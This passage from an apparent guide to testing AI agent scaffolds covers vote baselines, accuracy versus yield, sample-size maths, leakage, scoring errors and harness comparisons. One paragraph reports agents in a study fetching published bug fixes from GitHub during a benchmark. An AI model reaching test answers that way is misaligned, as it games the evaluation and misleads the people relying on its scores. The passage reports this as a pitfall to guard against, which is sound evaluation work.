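The developer sets the number of votes by dividing the full cost per request of the protocol with checks, including failed attempts and calls to the checker, by the cost of a plain run. If the protocol costs 20 cents per request and a plain run costs 4 cents, the vote uses five runs. Each run stops before payment, and the scaffold then books the flight that most of them chose.

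Without the voting version, a scaffold that retries can seem better through luck alone. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. A scaffold that makes five attempts can therefore score much higher even if its protocol adds nothing, as long as it can identify which attempt worked.

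The test includes a filler version because meaningless text can also help. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda found that filler raised the accuracy of some frontier models by up to 13 percentage points on synthetic tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. However, Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that rows of dots did not help LaMDA.

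Accuracy depends on the choice of filler. Lists of words made Qwen3.5-397B stop following the answer format, and its accuracy on multiplication fell to almost zero, while Fibonacci numbers raised it by 1.5 points. It is therefore worth testing several fillers on practice tasks and keeping the best. These experiments prevented the models from reasoning in words, so a reasoning model that already writes a long trace may gain less.

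Everything else has to be the same in all five versions. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, holds fixed the tasks, model version, software that runs the model, context window, time limit and random seeds. Limits on output length need particular care. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three coding scaffolds, or harnesses. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. The model reached the limit for a single response in 34 of its attempts with OpenCode, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code, one of the other harnesses, told the model to continue when it reached the limit.

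The test then runs as follows:

1. Collect requests whose right outcomes are known, and divide them at random into practice tasks and test tasks.
2. Write and adjust the protocol, filler and checks using only the practice tasks.
3. Run the plain version twice on the practice tasks, and count how many outcomes change.
4. Decide the smallest gain worth having, and calculate how many test tasks it takes to detect it.
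5. Write down which comparisons matter before seeing any test results.
6. Run all five versions on every test task, and score the results without knowing which version produced them.
7. For each version, report the cost, the number of answers returned and the number that were right.

### Accuracy and yield

The last step asks for two counts because an agent can raise its accuracy by declining to answer. Here are three invented versions of the flight-booking agent, each tested on 1,000 requests:

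| Version | Bookings made | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on bookings made | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| Withholds doubtful bookings | 800 | 740 | 60 | 92.5% | 74% |
| Repairs some mistakes | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 83% | 83% |

The version that withholds some answers looks by far the most accurate, but it completes 60 fewer requests than the plain version. If the plain version also got the same 740 requests right, the withholding version has solved nothing new. Only the version that repairs mistakes solves more requests than the plain one.

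Withholding can still be the best choice. If a correct booking saves $20 and a wrong one costs $200, the plain version loses $24,000 over the 1,000 requests, the repairing version loses $17,400, and the withholding version gains $2,800. If the agent only suggests flights and a wrong suggestion costs $2, the repairing version is best, with a gain of $16,260, compared with $15,600 for the plain version and $14,680 for the withholding version. Readers can't do this calculation if a developer reports only accuracy or only yield.

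A fair comparison also lets the voting version withhold answers to the 200 requests on which its votes were most divided. If it then gets about 740 of the other 800 right, the checks identified doubtful cases no better than counting votes does.

Letting models withhold answers doesn't always make the answers they do give more accurate. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models for probabilities on 100 questions about future events, using many different prompts. One prompt told the models to give no forecast if they thought they couldn't make one. It left 238 forecasts that could be compared with those from the basic prompt, while most other prompts left about 390. Those 238 were no more accurate than the basic prompt's forecasts on the same questions.

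InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a benchmark of six reliability methods. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Published rankings can also hide missing answers. Fronset, a company that ranks models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 8.64 out of 10 on one classification task in *Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet* (2026), although the model returned an answer in only 19% of attempts.

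### How many tasks the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 83%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real difference. The number of tasks is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / 0.03²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The variance *v* measures how much the difference between two versions' scores varies from task to task, with a right answer scoring 1 and a wrong one 0.

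If each version gets its own set of tasks, their variances add up. At 80% accuracy each is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so *v* is 0.32 and *n* is about 2,800 tasks per version. (Using 83% for the second version's variance lowers this to about 2,600.)

Many agent benchmarks are much smaller. The telecom test used for interwhen has 114 tasks. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of them in a single run, the standard error is

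√(0.8 × 0.2 / 114) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then extends from about 73% to 87%. That is good enough to detect a gain as large as interwhen's biggest, but not one of three points.

Some tasks are hard for every version. If the developer gives all versions the same tasks and compares results task by task, that shared difficulty cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models this way and found that *v* was usually about the same as the variance of a single model's scores. By that estimate, *v* is 0.16 here, so the test needs about 1,400 tasks.

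Two versions of one agent may agree more often than two different models, which further lowers the number of tasks needed. When Liu and Han reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with nothing changed, 6% to 8% of outcomes on their larger task set changed. If two versions disagree on 7% of tasks, *v* is about 0.07, and about 600 tasks are enough. The developer therefore reruns the plain version before choosing how many tasks to use.

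Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces the randomness that comes from the model's answers, but not the randomness that comes from which tasks are in the test. Suppose *v* is 0.16, with 0.12 coming from the answers and 0.04 from the tasks. With five runs of each task, *v* falls to 0.04 + 0.12/5 = 0.064.

| Design | *v* | Tasks | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each version | 0.32 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
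| Same tasks, one run each | 0.16 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Same tasks, five runs each | 0.064 | 560 | 2,800 |

Repeated runs therefore reduce the number of tasks needed, but not the amount of computing. They make sense when someone has to write each task by hand. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing or repeated runs, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

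Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst of ten identical runs on 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then output a plan to search for a piece of code, which led it to look in a single file, and it didn't fix the bug. The other output a plan to check the source, which led it to look in a whole folder, and it fixed the bug.

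Both of those runs used a temperature of zero, so that setting does not make an agent's behavior repeatable. It can also change the performance the developer is measuring. One agent's success rate fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero.

*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026), an engineer's account of a small experiment, reports ten identical runs on 150 mathematics problems, with scores from 81.3% to 86.0%. In 22% of the possible pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least 3 points, which someone comparing two prompts could easily mistake for an improvement. A paired test on the individual problems correctly found no difference in any of these pairs.

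Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. If the developer writes ten variations of each trip, an agent that misunderstands one will probably fail several of the others. Miller cites DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. The free software library *evalci* (2026) can make this correction and calculate sample sizes. It can also correct for testing several comparisons at once, which the developer needs to do because five versions make ten possible pairs.

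### Leakage and scoring errors

Leakage occurs when information about the test gets into the system being tested. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 200 test requests, and the developer reads the failures, writes rules that fix ten of them, and runs the same test again. The score rises by five points even if none of those rules would help with any other request. Once the developer has changed a check because of a test failure, they need new tasks to measure the gain. interwhen avoided this problem by looking for missing rules in ten separate training tasks.

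Similar requests can also leak between the practice tasks and the test. If the practice tasks include a trip to Portland on Friday and the test includes the same trip on Saturday, a rule written for the first will probably fix the second. It is safer to keep all variations of a trip in one set or the other.

An agent with web access may look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked access to the rest of the internet. Such leakage can also favour one version over another, because a protocol that tells the agent to gather more evidence gives it more chances to find the solution.

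Mistakes in scoring can have the same effect. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on the GSM8K word problems. One contained only the question, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third, called "Sculpting", added rules such as using only the numbers in the problem and no outside common sense. The first scoring program took the last number in each reply as the answer, so it read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. It misread about 15% of replies in a trial run.

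Khan's corrected program first looks for the words "Final Answer:", which only the Sculpting prompt requires. Replies to the other prompts are more likely to depend on the less reliable methods it tries next. Khan also wrote the Sculpting rules after studying models' errors in preliminary experiments, and does not mention keeping the problems used in those experiments out of the test.

On OpenAI's gpt-4o, Sculpting beat the step-by-step prompt by four problems out of 100. Some of the step-by-step failures that Khan describes are doubtful. In one, the model reaches the right answer, 540 metres. Another asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The model answered 17, which is correct because the gaps between the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the answer key has 18.

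*Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* finds that wrong labels are pervasive in popular benchmarks and hide real failures. Wrong labels matter most when testing strong models. If a model is marked wrong on 3% of tasks and 2% of the answer key is wrong, most of its apparent errors may not be errors.

Scoring errors can affect one version more than another in a comparison. When Bhat and colleagues had reviewers correct a benchmark's scoring, Forethought's score rose more than plain prompting's did. The developer can limit the work by reviewing only the tasks on which two versions gave different answers, including those where the scoring program marked both wrong. The reviewer should not know which version gave which answer.

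### When the model changes

Khan's paper is best known for its claim of a "Prompting Inversion", in which rules that help one generation of models harm the next:

| Prompt | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-4o | gpt-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 88% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 96.4% |
| Sculpting | 93% | 97% | 94.0% |

Khan tested the two older models on 100 problems each and gpt-5 on 1,317, running every combination once. The evidence that Sculpting harmed gpt-5 is fairly convincing, because the model made 79 errors with Sculpting and 48 with the step-by-step prompt. Some of the Sculpting errors came from reading the rules too literally. In one problem, a stallholder sells cups at $2 each on Monday and "at the same price" on Tuesday. The model, which had been told not to use common sense, replied that it could not determine the total.

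The evidence for the earlier benefit is much weaker. If two equally good prompts disagree on four problems, one of them will get all four right by chance one time in eight. Given this and the doubtful scoring, the paper does not establish that Sculpting ever helped. It is unclear which model produced the last column, since the version name Khan gives for gpt-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

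Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) account for randomness more carefully in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton business school report. They asked eight models 198 hard science questions, 25 times with each prompt. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. Among reasoning models, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt also made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer.

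The models also became less consistent, which was not visible in the average. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly all 25 times fell by 13.1 points. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, it fell by 17.2 points. A traveller who uses the flight-booking agent every week will notice such unreliability, so the developer should also report how many tasks each version completes in all of its runs.

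Schoenegger and colleagues tested more elaborate instructions, though mostly on models without built-in reasoning. They compared 37 prompts with a basic request for a probability. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The models averaged about 0.21. In the main analysis, only two prompts differed significantly from the basic one, and both were worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning and raised the score by 0.030. The other had the model propose several answers, evaluate them and select one, and raised it by 0.033. Self-critique and simulated debate made no detectable difference.

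In a simpler analysis that ignored the repeated use of the same questions and models, three prompts helped even after correction for multiple tests. All three had the model step back from the details or start from how often similar events happen. The researchers then combined the promising prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the combinations was significantly better than the basic request after correction for multiple tests. A five-step procedure written by expert human forecasters made the forecasts worse. With only 100 questions, the study could have missed small gains, but a developer would have had no good reason to adopt any of these prompts.

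Step-by-step prompts do not affect all newer models in the same way. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), they improved GPT-5-Thinking's results on a planning task but worsened those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most accurate model that Ariel and colleagues tested still gained from such prompts when its reasoning mode was off. Generic instructions to reason are becoming less useful overall, but the trend is too uneven to predict their effect on a particular model.

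These studies changed only the prompt. Several 2026 papers report that the whole scaffold, or harness, still makes a large difference. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of difficult programming tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. *Doc2Harness* cites a benchmark in which the choice of harness changed scores by up to 27.4 points, nearly as much as the choice of model. *Mingbird* cites differences of up to 28 points on a test of general assistants.

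Liu and Han are sceptical of such figures because most come from single runs and some harnesses were poorly connected to the benchmark. In the study with the 27.4-point range, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. When Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as running the same harness again. Changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they ran in all three harnesses, solved 36 or 37 of the tasks with Claude Code, 37 with the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

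Liu and Han did find real effects in particular combinations of harness and model, but not always in the same direction. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Because they swapped whole harnesses, their results don't show how much an agent would gain from added checks.

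A new model is therefore a reason to repeat the test, at least for the plain version, the plain version with voting and the protocol with checks. The developer should keep the test tasks private, because a new model may have seen published ones in training. Each version also needs at least two runs. On Liu and Han's larger task set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in their first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored a statistically significant 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, but no difference was significant when the two runs were combined.
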